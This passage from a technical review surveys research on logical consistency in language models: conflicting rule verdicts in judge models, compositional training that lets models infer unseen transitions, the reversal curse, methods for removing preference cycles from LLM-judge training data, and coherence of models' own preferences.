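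Disagreement between contexts also persists in much newer and larger models. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, whether conversations broke any of a set of rules. They compared each model's verdict on the whole set with its verdicts on the rules one at a time. The verdicts conflicted in roughly 10 to 30 per cent of cases with two rules, and in 40 to 80 per cent with 57 rules. Some increase is expected because each added rule is another chance to disagree, but the models were also more lenient about most rules when they saw the whole set. For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that advice about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old broke a rule on regulated advice, but found no violation when that rule appeared among the others.

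Context can matter here too, because lawyers often interpret one rule in light of the rules around it. Consistency training substantially reduced the conflicts in Gemma-4-31B, one of the six models. Liao and colleagues trained the model to make its verdicts on the whole set match its separate verdicts, but they consider the opposite direction equally valid and want developers to choose explicitly.

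## Models trained on single steps and tested on what the steps imply

Ordinary training teaches a model facts one at a time and leaves it to work out what they jointly imply. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds where the training facts and an unstated rule together determine the answers to questions the model has never seen. Models trained on identical facts inferred either nearly all of these answers or almost none, depending on which parts of the training examples they could see.

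### One rule and one missing step

Each world has a finite set of states and a few actions, and each action leads from every state to exactly one next state. In the smallest example, the states 0, 1, 2 and 3 form a circle. Action L moves one place down and action R moves one place up, so L leads from 0 to 3 and R from 3 to 0. In every state, R undoes L and L undoes R.

This world has eight transitions, four for each action. Suppose a model is trained on all of them except R from state 1. R must lead from 1 back to 2, because L leads from 2 to 1 and R undoes L. The model can learn that R undoes L only from the rest of the circle, which contains three examples of it.

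A model that answers that R leads from 1 to 3 is wrong but not necessarily incoherent. Its eight answers would all be true in a world where R doesn't always undo L, and they conflict only if we count the rule that R always undoes L as a ninth answer. The experiments therefore test whether a model's answers fit a world where the rule evident from its training data holds everywhere, which is slightly different from testing whether they are coherent.

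The main experiments used worlds with 1,024 states. The actions were random except that they obeyed the chosen rule, so the numbering of the states carried no information about the transitions. Detkov and Thomson held out a tenth of one action's transitions, and each held-out transition could be deduced from the rule and the remaining transitions.

### Showing or hiding the middle state

Both training methods use the same paths through a world. One path in the small example starts at 2, takes L to 1 and takes L again to 0. The model has to predict 1 and then 0 from these inputs:

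| Training method | Input for predicting 1 | Input for predicting 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Next-state | 2, L | 2, L, 1, L |
| Compositional | 2, L | 2, L, L |

In next-state training, the second prediction is another single step, because the model's input includes state 1. Compositional training hides that state, so the model has to combine two actions. The test questions cover only single steps, so neither method has an advantage from practising the test format.

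The table gives the average accuracy on held-out transitions for four types of network, including transformers, after training on two-step paths.

| Rule | Next-state | Compositional |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions undo each other | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| Two actions give the same result in either order | 0.7% | 99.9% |
| One action equals two others in succession | 0.1% | 88.8% |
| Two actions are identical | 100% | 100% |
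| Repeating an action four times returns to the start | 0.1% | 0% |

On the first three rules, compositional training averaged 96 per cent, while next-state training averaged under 1 per cent, no better than guessing. Since both methods used the same paths, the difference came from the form of the training objective, not its coverage.

Next-state training worked only in worlds where the two actions were identical, and the models often behaved as if this were true of every world. In the other worlds, 64 per cent of their errors came from giving one action the destination of another. In the small example, a model making this error would answer that R leads from 1 to 0 because L does, although the training data show R and L leading to different states from every other starting state.

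Even with compositional training, the models learned the rule late. In the world where two actions undo each other, transformers fitted all the training transitions within 1,200 steps but needed 16,000 to get half of the held-out ones right. Next-state training might therefore just have needed more time or a larger model, so Detkov and Thomson increased the model from 0.33 to 5.6 million parameters, the world from 1,024 to 8,192 states, and the training to as many as 300,000 steps. Accuracy with next-state training stayed at chance throughout, while a compositionally trained model reached 97 per cent in the largest world.

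Coverage still matters for compositional training. For a rule that made one action equal to two others in succession, accuracy was 2 per cent when the model saw 31 examples of the rule, 24 per cent with 256, and 93 per cent with 922.

### Why one loss leaves the rule open

A linear model shows how hiding a state can make this difference. It represents each state $s$ by a vector $x_s$ and each action $a$ by a matrix $M_a$. A final matrix $U$ turns the resulting vector into a prediction, so the prediction for a single step is $UM_ax_s$.

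Suppose we replace every $M_a$ by $GM_a$ and $U$ by $UG^{-1}$, where $G$ is any invertible matrix. The prediction doesn't change:

$$UG^{-1}\,GM_ax_s=UM_ax_s.$$

The next-state loss is therefore the same for every $G$. But if R undoes L in the original model, so that $M_RM_L$ is the identity matrix $I$, the product $GM_RGM_L$ will usually not be the identity. So a model that has this rule can have the same loss as one that lacks it. This is possible because the loss only requires that applying $U$ to an action's output vector give the correct next state. That vector need not resemble the one that represents the same state as an input.

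Compositional training also fits the two-step prediction $UM_bM_ax_s$. The same replacement would turn this into $UM_bGM_ax_s$, which is generally a different prediction. The two-step prediction must also match the same target as $UM_bx_{a(s)}$, the single-step prediction from the hidden state $a(s)$. The simplest way to do this is for $M_ax_s$ to equal $x_{a(s)}$, so that each state has the same vector whether the model reaches it or starts from it.

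If this equality holds on all the transitions the model has seen, the rule follows. Every path out by L and back by R from a state $u$ gives $M_RM_Lx_u=x_u$. The linear models had 1,024 states but only 32 dimensions, so the vectors $x_u$ will normally span the whole space, which forces $M_RM_L=I$. In the small example, the model has seen L lead from 2 to 1, so $x_1=M_Lx_2$ and

$$M_Rx_1=M_RM_Lx_2=x_2.$$

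The argument doesn't prove that training will find this solution, because different vectors can produce the same prediction. Detkov and Thomson therefore measured the cosine similarity between $M_ax_s$ and $x_{a(s)}$, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. In worlds where two actions undo each other, the similarity averaged 0.89 on seen transitions after compositional training and 0.00 after next-state training. The linear models' accuracy on held-out transitions was 93 per cent after compositional training and 0 per cent after next-state training.

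A model can learn global structure even when its training loss doesn't require it. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models to memorize which points in a network are neighbours. The models' internal vectors came to reflect distances between points that had never appeared together, even without training on longer paths. But in their large path-finding task, the researchers had to supply every link in both directions.

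### Proof depth

The transitions in these experiments followed from ones the model had seen in a single round of reasoning. Detkov and Thomson define a transition's proof depth as the minimum number of rounds needed to derive it. Each round can use the results of earlier rounds, much like the repeated passes that enforce $k$-consistency.

Suppose actions F and R give the same result in either order, and a model is trained on steps in which F leads from 1 to 0, R from 0 to 2, and R from 1 to 3. Taking F and then R from 1 ends at 2, so taking R and then F must end there too. This implies that F leads from 3 to 2, a fact with proof depth 1. If the training steps also include R leading from 3 to 5 and from 2 to 4, then F must lead from 5 to 4. This second fact depends on the first, so it has proof depth 2 unless there is a shorter derivation.

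Detkov and Thomson held out transitions at depths from 1 to 8. After training on two-step paths, transformers were right about 95 per cent of transitions at depth 1, 49 per cent at depth 2, 15 per cent at depth 3 and 5 per cent at depth 4. At greater depths, accuracy was at chance. A program that applied the rule exactly would get every transition right, so a tester who checked only immediate consequences would greatly overestimate how well these models had learned the rule.

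Longer training paths improved accuracy. Three-step paths raised it by 43 percentage points at depth 2 and by an average of 19 points at depths 3 to 8. Four-step paths added another 14 points at depths 3 to 8, but accuracy at the greatest depths still levelled off at about 20 per cent. The number of training steps was the same in each case, but a four-step path contains twice as many predictions as a two-step path, so some of the improvement may come from the extra predictions. The length of the training paths does not strictly limit what a model can infer. Dragonevskiy's models similarly improved slightly on three-statement patterns after training on two-statement ones.

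The models learned the transitions in order of depth. With four-step paths, they reached half their final accuracy after 26,000 training steps at depth 1, 50,000 at depth 2, 102,000 at depth 3 and 236,000 at depth 4. Depths 5 to 8 reached that point almost together, at around 370,000. Only 3 per cent of the models' correct inferences came without the held-out transitions those inferences depended on, compared with 11 per cent when Detkov and Thomson shuffled the transitions within each depth. This suggests that the models derived later inferences from earlier ones, and didn't just find the deeper transitions harder.

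### Language models and scanned homes

Detkov and Thomson also fine-tuned language models on relations from Wikidata, an online database, after renaming the people. One version of the training data used next-state phrasing, which includes the person in the middle, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other used compositional phrasing, which leaves that person out, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions also included the single facts.

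The first four models had between 270 million and 4 billion parameters. With compositional phrasing, they averaged 73 per cent on held-out grandparents and 45 per cent on held-out predecessors and successors. With next-state phrasing, they averaged 1 per cent. In a larger test, Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned from Wikipedia-style articles about 1,019 or 4,086 people. They averaged 81 per cent on held-out grandparents with compositional phrasing and 0 per cent with next-state phrasing.

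A model can pass this test without joining two separate facts. One compositional article states that Charity Hopkins's mother's father was Andrew Ling, and the test asks for her maternal grandfather, so the model only needs to learn that the two phrases mean the same thing. Detkov and Thomson tested how much this shortcut matters in an artificial world by removing the two-step paths that matched held-out transitions. Accuracy with compositional training fell from 92 to 50 per cent, while accuracy with next-state training was zero with or without those paths.

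In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found a stricter limit. They trained small GPT-2 models on facts about invented people and asked questions such as when someone's friend was born. If the training data had combined the two facts about a person without naming the friend, accuracy was 54 per cent for ordinary sentences and 71 per cent for a structured format. Accuracy was 2 per cent if the combined sentences always named the friend, and at most 2 per cent for people who appeared only in single facts, even when the model had learned most of those facts.

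A different architecture can overcome this limit. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) designed transformers that run their layers twice and pass the middle entity to the second run as if it were an input word. When trained to predict only the final answer, two of the three versions ended at 96 to 100 per cent accuracy on questions whose middle entity had never played that role in training. A standard transformer never exceeded 1.2 per cent. When trained to predict every word instead, one of the two successful versions failed completely, while the other reached an average peak of 78 per cent and ended between 14 and 86 per cent, depending on the run.

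Compositional training also outperformed next-state training in models that predict what a camera will see as it moves through scanned homes. A model with 174 million parameters that predicted from images averaged 66 per cent on held-out movements with compositional training and 13 per cent with next-state training. Such errors can mislead a planner. In one home, a planner that relied on a next-state model missed 40 per cent of its goals, while one that used only the transitions seen in training missed 4 per cent.

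### Siblings, cycles and chance

The language models did not learn from either phrasing that if Bram is Dana's parent, Dana is Bram's child. This inference holds however many children Bram has, and the scoring allowed for siblings. But going from Dana to a parent and then to one of that parent's children may lead to a sibling instead of back to Dana, and parents in the data had 2.5 children on average.

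Detkov and Thomson tested this explanation with artificial family trees. Compositional training reached 99 per cent accuracy when every parent had one child, 63 per cent when a tenth of parents had a second, and at most 3 per cent when three quarters or more did. Accuracy fell by similar amounts when each parent had only one child but added false facts broke the out-and-back pattern to the same degree. The models had apparently learned that one action undoes another, rather than the logical relation between parent and child.

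Compositional training also failed on rules under which repeating one action three, four or five times returns to the start. It failed even when the training paths contained the whole cycle, and training ten times longer on the four-step rule didn't help. The cause seems to be the other action in these worlds, which was arbitrary. Fitting both actions with one consistent set of vectors would have taken far more dimensions than the model had. When Detkov and Thomson replaced the arbitrary action with one that did nothing, accuracy on the four-step rule rose from 0 to 99 per cent. So training on a rule's whole cycle is not enough if the model cannot represent the states in a way that makes the rule useful.

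Most of these experiments concern facts that are certain, not probabilities or preferences. In one exception, Detkov and Thomson gave the actions random outcomes. Models trained compositionally still ranked the right next state first for at least 99 per cent of held-out transitions, compared with at most 1 per cent for models trained on next states. The probabilities were less accurate than the rankings. In the noisiest world where the order of actions didn't matter, each action had a 0.5 chance of leading to its usual destination, but the model gave the held-out destinations a probability of only about 0.125. If its other probabilities were right, it would give the same destination a probability of 0.25 when the actions were taken in one order and about 0.06 in the other.

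### The reversal curse

These experiments follow earlier work on a simpler failure. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Given a description, the model produced the right name 96.7 per cent of the time if the description had come first in training, but almost never if the name had come first. The training data also included other facts stated in both orders, but the model did not generalise from these to facts stated in only one. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people, naming a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time but the celebrity, given the parent, only 33 per cent of the time.

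The usual explanation is that models learn to predict text from left to right. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that training on "A is B" directly rewards predicting B after A, but not A after B. Models can still reverse a fact when it is in their prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) found almost perfect accuracy when the facts were in the prompt, and near-zero accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts. The problem was largely fixed when the fine-tuning data also included inferences that a model had drawn from the prompt. Even ordinary fine-tuning produced some correct reversals when the facts belonged to a richer body of related knowledge.

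Another remedy is to hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found that this worked only if the model sometimes had to predict the first entity from the rest of the sentence. On a simple dataset, accuracy fell from about 100 per cent to zero when it never had to. This remedy therefore adds the reverse question to the training, whereas compositional training never includes the held-out step. The researchers found no sign that the models stored a fact and its reverse together or learned a general way to get from one to the other, although their method could detect only linear relations. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that models able to use context from both sides still sometimes fail at reversal.

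Two other approaches avoid training on the reversed facts. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added statements such as "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice". These have the form of compositional training because they go from Alice to her husband and back without naming him. The added statements raised accuracy on reversed facts from near zero to about 50 per cent in a model with one billion parameters, but the model tended to learn a shortcut and answer that Bob's wife is Bob. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent when the names were single-token numbers and 10 per cent when they were three tokens long. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, changed the architecture and report that their design breaks the curse without specialized training data.

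In large commercial models, the remaining problem is mostly recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95 to 98 per cent of the facts when given the text that originally preceded them. Across the models, reversed questions were harder than direct ones when the model had to produce the answer, but no harder when it could choose from a list. When allowed to reason before answering, the models recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not reliably recall directly, with some of the largest gains on reversed questions.

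## Language-model judges trained on preferences without cycles

A trainer can make the whole training set consistent beforehand, rather than leave the model to work out what separate facts jointly imply. Researchers have tried this with language-model judges by removing preference cycles from the comparisons used to train them. The trained judges still form some cycles on new material, but fewer than before.

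A judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one. Developers use these verdicts to rank competing models and to reward a model during training. Comparing two answers is easier than ordering twenty, so developers often build a ranking from many separate comparisons. The judge makes each comparison without seeing the others, so its verdicts can form cycles.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, describe two situations that tend to produce them. In one, the answers are so close in quality that the judge can't reliably tell them apart. In the other, the criteria conflict. Suppose three answers place as follows, and the judge prefers whichever of two answers is better on most criteria:

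| | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| **B** | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| **C** | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A judge that compares answers on rigour, vividness and richness, and prefers the one that wins on two of the three, can produce a cycle even though it applies the same rule every time. This happens when A beats B on rigour and vividness, B beats C on rigour and richness, and C beats A on vividness and richness. Many judges also favour the first answer shown, or the second, so presentation order can create cycles too.

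### Turning noisy comparisons into a ranking

In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured three kinds of consistency. For transitivity, they drew random sets of five items and counted how many contained no cycle. Order invariance is the share of pairs for which the verdict stays the same when the order of the items is swapped. Negation invariance is the share for which the answer reverses when the question asks which item is worse instead of which is better.

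The tests covered ten models from 2023 and 2024. When the models judged the coherence of summaries, transitivity ranged from 82.5 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 96.2 per cent for Phi-3-medium. Random verdicts on five items would be transitive 12 per cent of the time, because only 120 of the 1,024 possible sets of verdicts are rankings. Order invariance was lower than transitivity, at 53 to 78 per cent.

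The published algorithm for measuring transitivity shows the judge each pair once, with the item that comes earlier in the list first. A judge that always chose the first item it saw would therefore reproduce the order of the list and score 100 per cent. This may partly explain why Mistral-7B scored 95 per cent on transitivity but only 60 per cent on order invariance.

REPAIR, the method that Liu, Guo and colleagues propose, cleans the training data in three steps:

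1. It gives each item a score, which is its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons it took part in.
2. It ranks the items by score.
3. It replaces the original comparisons with those that follow from the ranking, in both orders of presentation. It can also add the question of which item is worse.

The researchers started with about 14,800 human comparisons of summaries and reversed 10 per cent of them at random to imitate noise. REPAIR turned these into 30,900 comparisons without cycles, or 61,800 with the negated questions. They then trained three copies of Llama-3-8B and tested them on new summaries:

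| Training data | Agreement with people | Transitivity (sets of five) | Order invariance | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| REPAIR | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| REPAIR with negated questions | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Training on any comparisons, even noisy ones, produced most of the improvement in transitivity. REPAIR then cut the share of sets with a cycle from 8.1 to 4.6 per cent. It did not improve consistency under negation until the training data included negated questions. Similarly, correcting Paleka and colleagues' forecasts for one consistency check did not reliably improve their results on the others.

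The extra gain from REPAIR is about as large as the variation between tests, since the untrained model scored 81.1 per cent in this test and 84.7 per cent in another. But the gain appeared repeatedly. With equal amounts of training data, transitivity was 92.4 per cent for noisy comparisons and 96.3 per cent for REPAIR, although agreement with people fell from 71.3 to 69.1 per cent. When the task was to judge which passage best answers a search query, transitivity rose from 86.7 to 91.3 per cent. These experiments show that REPAIR can undo artificial noise, but they don't show whether it improves on ordinary annotations, because none of them trained a model on the original human comparisons.

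REPAIR can also lose correct information. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, then B and C each have one win and one loss, so REPAIR treats them as tied even though B beat C directly. Liu, Guo and colleagues found slightly higher transitivity with two ranking methods that account for indirect comparisons.

### Deleting verdicts that contribute to cycles

ELSPR deletes comparisons instead of adding them. Yu and colleagues had a large model, Qwen2.5-Max, judge pairs of answers that 14 models had given to open-ended questions. It judged each pair in both orders, and they counted conflicting verdicts as a tie. Their program then found groups of three or more answers in which a chain of wins and ties led from every answer to every other. Within each group, it ranked the answers by how many others each one beat or tied with, and deleted the verdicts that disagreed with this ranking. About 80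 per cent of the data remained after the deletions.

The researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the verdicts before and after filtering, and tested it on answers from seven other models. They measured non-transitivity as the share of answers that belong to a group of this kind, excluding groups in which every pair is tied. This share averaged 64.3 per cent after training on the unfiltered verdicts and 50.5 per cent after training on the filtered ones, a drop of 13.8 percentage points, or about a fifth. Deleting a random 20 per cent of the data had little effect, so it mattered which verdicts were removed. A Llama model improved by a similar amount, from 60.6 to 48.1 per cent.

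The filtered judge was also more transitive than its teacher, Qwen2.5-Max, which had a non-transitivity rate of 68 per cent. But half of all answers still belonged to a non-transitive group, and agreement with people rose by only 0.6 percentage points. When the judges could also declare a tie, the non-transitivity rates after filtering were between 69 and 74 per cent on four sets of questions. On the fifth set, filtering raised the rate from 83 to 86 per cent.

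Cycles remain partly because both methods make the data consistent without changing what the training rewards. Each example is still a single comparison, so training does not penalize the model when three new verdicts form a cycle. A judge that gave every answer a fixed numerical score, without seeing the alternatives, could never produce a cycle, but it is difficult to make those scores as useful as direct comparisons.

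### Filtering a reward during training

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, leave the judge unchanged and remove cycles from its verdicts before turning them into rewards. In their method, called topological consensus rewards, a model writes several answers to a question and a judge compares every pair. Because finding the order that fits the most verdicts is computationally hard, the method uses a fast procedure to approximate it. The method then drops the verdicts that conflict with this approximate order and rewards each answer by its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

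The method assumes that most cycles come from random errors. If a judge mistakenly prefers a poor answer to a good one, that verdict forms a cycle with almost every answer of intermediate quality, as in the hundred-option ranking. A correct verdict belongs to a cycle only if the judge has made a mistake elsewhere. In simulations with 8 to 12 answers and a known true ranking, 85 per cent of the verdicts the method dropped were errors, compared with 20 per cent of all verdicts.

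Training with the filtered rewards helped only slightly. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, a Qwen3-14B model scored 52.9 with filtered rewards and 51.6 with plain win rates, and each score varied by about one point between runs. Rewards based on separate numerical scores, which can't form cycles, gave 48.4, slightly below the untrained model's 49.1, but they did better than plain win rates on another benchmark, MT-Bench. These tests measured how well the trained model answers questions, so they don't show whether its own preferences became more coherent.

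### Why the rates are not comparable

Liu, Zhang and colleagues found cycles in 5 to 9 per cent of evaluations, while Yu and colleagues report rates above 50 per cent. This doesn't mean that the first group had better judges. Suppose a judge ranks seven answers consistently, except that it prefers the worst to the best. The same mistake gives very different rates:

| What the measure counts | Result |
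|---|---|
| Triples that form a cycle | 5 of 35 (14%) |
| Sets of four with any cycle, as in *Voting with the Graph* | 10 of 35 (29%) |
| Sets of five with any cycle, as in *Aligning with Logic* | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Answers in a non-transitive group, as in *ELSPR* | 7 of 7 (100%) |

The measures can rank two judges in opposite orders. Suppose a second judge always prefers the best answer to the other six but has as many cyclic triples as possible among those six. Then 8 of the 35 triples are cyclic, more than for the first judge, but only six of the seven answers belong to a non-transitive group.

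Ties make the comparison harder still. *Voting with the Graph* leaves them out, so a judge can lower its cycle rate by declaring more ties. With one prompt, cycles appeared in 6.7 per cent of cases and accuracy was 85.7 per cent. With a prompt that produced more ties, cycles fell to 2.3 per cent and accuracy to 76.8 per cent. In *ELSPR*, ties can raise the non-transitivity rate. If A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C, all three count as non-transitive, although no strict preferences form a cycle.

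Inconsistency also depends on which answers are compared, because close calls produce more of it. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that contribute most to inconsistency scores often matter least for recovering a ranking. For example, swapping the 27th and 28th of a hundred answers hardly changes the ranking.

A judge without cycles can still be unreliable. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that draws a new ranking at random for each run and follows it throughout. It never forms a cycle within a run, but its rankings from different runs are unrelated. In the paper's experiments, three models prioritized households for homelessness services and patients for emergency care. The Llama model had the fewest cyclic triples, but the Qwen model's rankings were the most stable across runs.

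### Loops without triangles

As with the hundred options, checking triples can miss a cycle if the judge has compared only some of the pairs. Suppose the judge compares four systems in only four pairs, and A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each with log-odds of 1, or about 73 per cent of the time. These results form a cycle, but no three of the systems have all been compared with one another, so there is no complete triple to check.

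Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, describe a method that detects such loops. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the log-odds that system $i$ beats system $j$. The method looks for scores $s_i$ whose differences fit the results as closely as possible, by minimizing

$$\sum_{(i,j)}\big(Y_{ij}-(s_i-s_j)\big)^2$$

over the pairs that have met. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, which is easy to solve. In the ring, the best scores are all equal, and they explain none of the results.

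The method also detects inconsistencies that involve no preference cycle. Suppose A instead beats D with log-odds of 1. The ranking A, B, C, D fits every result, but the first three results imply that A should beat D by 3. The best-fitting scores place neighbours 0.5 apart, which gives A a lead of 1.5 over D and leaves an error of 0.5 on each of the four comparisons. The squares of the original log-odds add up to 4, of which the scores account for 3 and the inconsistency around the loop accounts for 1.

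Jiang and colleagues divide whatever the scores can't explain into two parts. The first, called the curl, is inconsistency that shows up in triangles. For three systems that have all met, it is visible in the sum

$$Y_{ij}+Y_{jk}+Y_{ki},$$

which is zero if the results fit a set of scores. The second, called the harmonic part, adds up to zero around every triangle but not around some longer loop. The scores, the curl and the harmonic part are mutually orthogonal, so their squared sizes add up to that of the original results.

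In the original ring, all of the inconsistency is harmonic. Suppose A and C also meet, and A beats C with log-odds $x$. The sum around A, B and C is $2-x$, and the sum around A, C and D is $2+x$. These add up to 4 whatever $x$ is, so at least one triangle must be inconsistent. Once every pair has met, no harmonic part can remain. This is the log-odds version of the result that checking every triple is enough.

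This matters for training data, because people rarely compare every pair. The human comparisons that REPAIR started from had a transitivity of 98.4 per cent before the researchers added noise, but they included only about six comparisons per text. Some sets of five summaries had too few compared pairs to contain a cycle. The 98.4 per cent is therefore not comparable with the trained model's 95.4 per cent, which came from comparing every pair.

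Jiang and colleagues suggest that if most of the inconsistency is in triangles, the order of closely ranked items is unreliable but the broad ranking is sound. This is only a rule of thumb. In the hundred-option example, all the inconsistency is in triangles because the agent has compared every pair, yet the reversed comparison is between the first option and the last.

### Models' own preferences

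Researchers have also looked for cycles in models' own preferences. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested whether a utility function could fit models' choices across many scenarios, and found that preferences became more coherent as models became more capable.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a similar trend across 20 models. In choices based on material from the question site Quora, the correlation between a model's capability and its probability of forming a cycle was −0.67. But some of the less capable models chose mostly by an option's position. Without the most position-biased models, the correlation was −0.60 on the Quora material and only −0.25 on GDPval, a set of professional tasks, where the trend could easily be chance. The paper's preferred figures include all the models, because cycles are incoherent whatever causes them. Including them all is reasonable for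 predicting behaviour, but a model that learns to ignore position has not necessarily developed more coherent values.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities, which put the options in a single ranking, predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. High accuracy doesn't rule out cycles, though. The hundred-option agent has a cycle even though it departs from its ranking only once.

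A tester can look for such faults more directly by improving one of the options. If a model prefers saving ten people to some other outcome, it should also prefer saving eleven people to that outcome. If it prefers the other outcome to saving eleven, but also prefers saving eleven to saving ten, its three preferences form a cycle. Random pairs of unrelated options would rarely include all three comparisons.

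Results on gambles are less favourable. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) tested the four axioms of expected utility and found widespread violations, though fewer when models used more reasoning. This need not conflict with the findings of Mazeika and colleagues, because a utility function can fit most choices well even if some violate an axiom.

The effect of reasoning is harder to reconcile with the results for judges. When Liu, Guo and colleagues asked their ten models to reason step by step about summaries, transitivity fell for every model, from 93 to 79 per cent for DeepSeek-V2 and from 88 to 43 per cent for Llama-2-7B. The researchers suspect that the models applied different standards in different comparisons. Newer models trained specifically to reason may apply their standards more consistently.

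### Cycles that carry information

Removing cycles makes sense if they are mistakes, but some may reflect what a person or model actually prefers. Jiang and colleagues point out that majority votes can form a cycle, as can the preferences of one person who weighs several criteria. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several rankings describe models' choices better than one. If so, a filter that keeps only verdicts that fit a single ranking could discard part of a stable pattern.

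The three methods handle such a cycle differently. In the example with rigour, vividness and richness, each answer has one win and one loss. REPAIR treats all three answers as tied and derives no comparisons from them. ELSPR also treats them as tied and deletes every win and loss among them. Topological consensus rewards drop one verdict and rank the answers by the other two, although the verdicts provide no basis for choosing which one to drop. Liu, Zhang and colleagues accept that their method may remove valid preferences when cycles are genuine.

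A developer could avoid this loss by asking the judge about each criterion separately, since the three answers have a clear order on each one. The developer would then need explicit weights to combine the criteria into a single ranking. Without those weights, the ranking can depend on how the software breaks a cycle. Pokharel and colleagues warn that this is unfair when the ranking decides which households get help first, because a household's place may depend on an arbitrary choice between contradictory verdicts.
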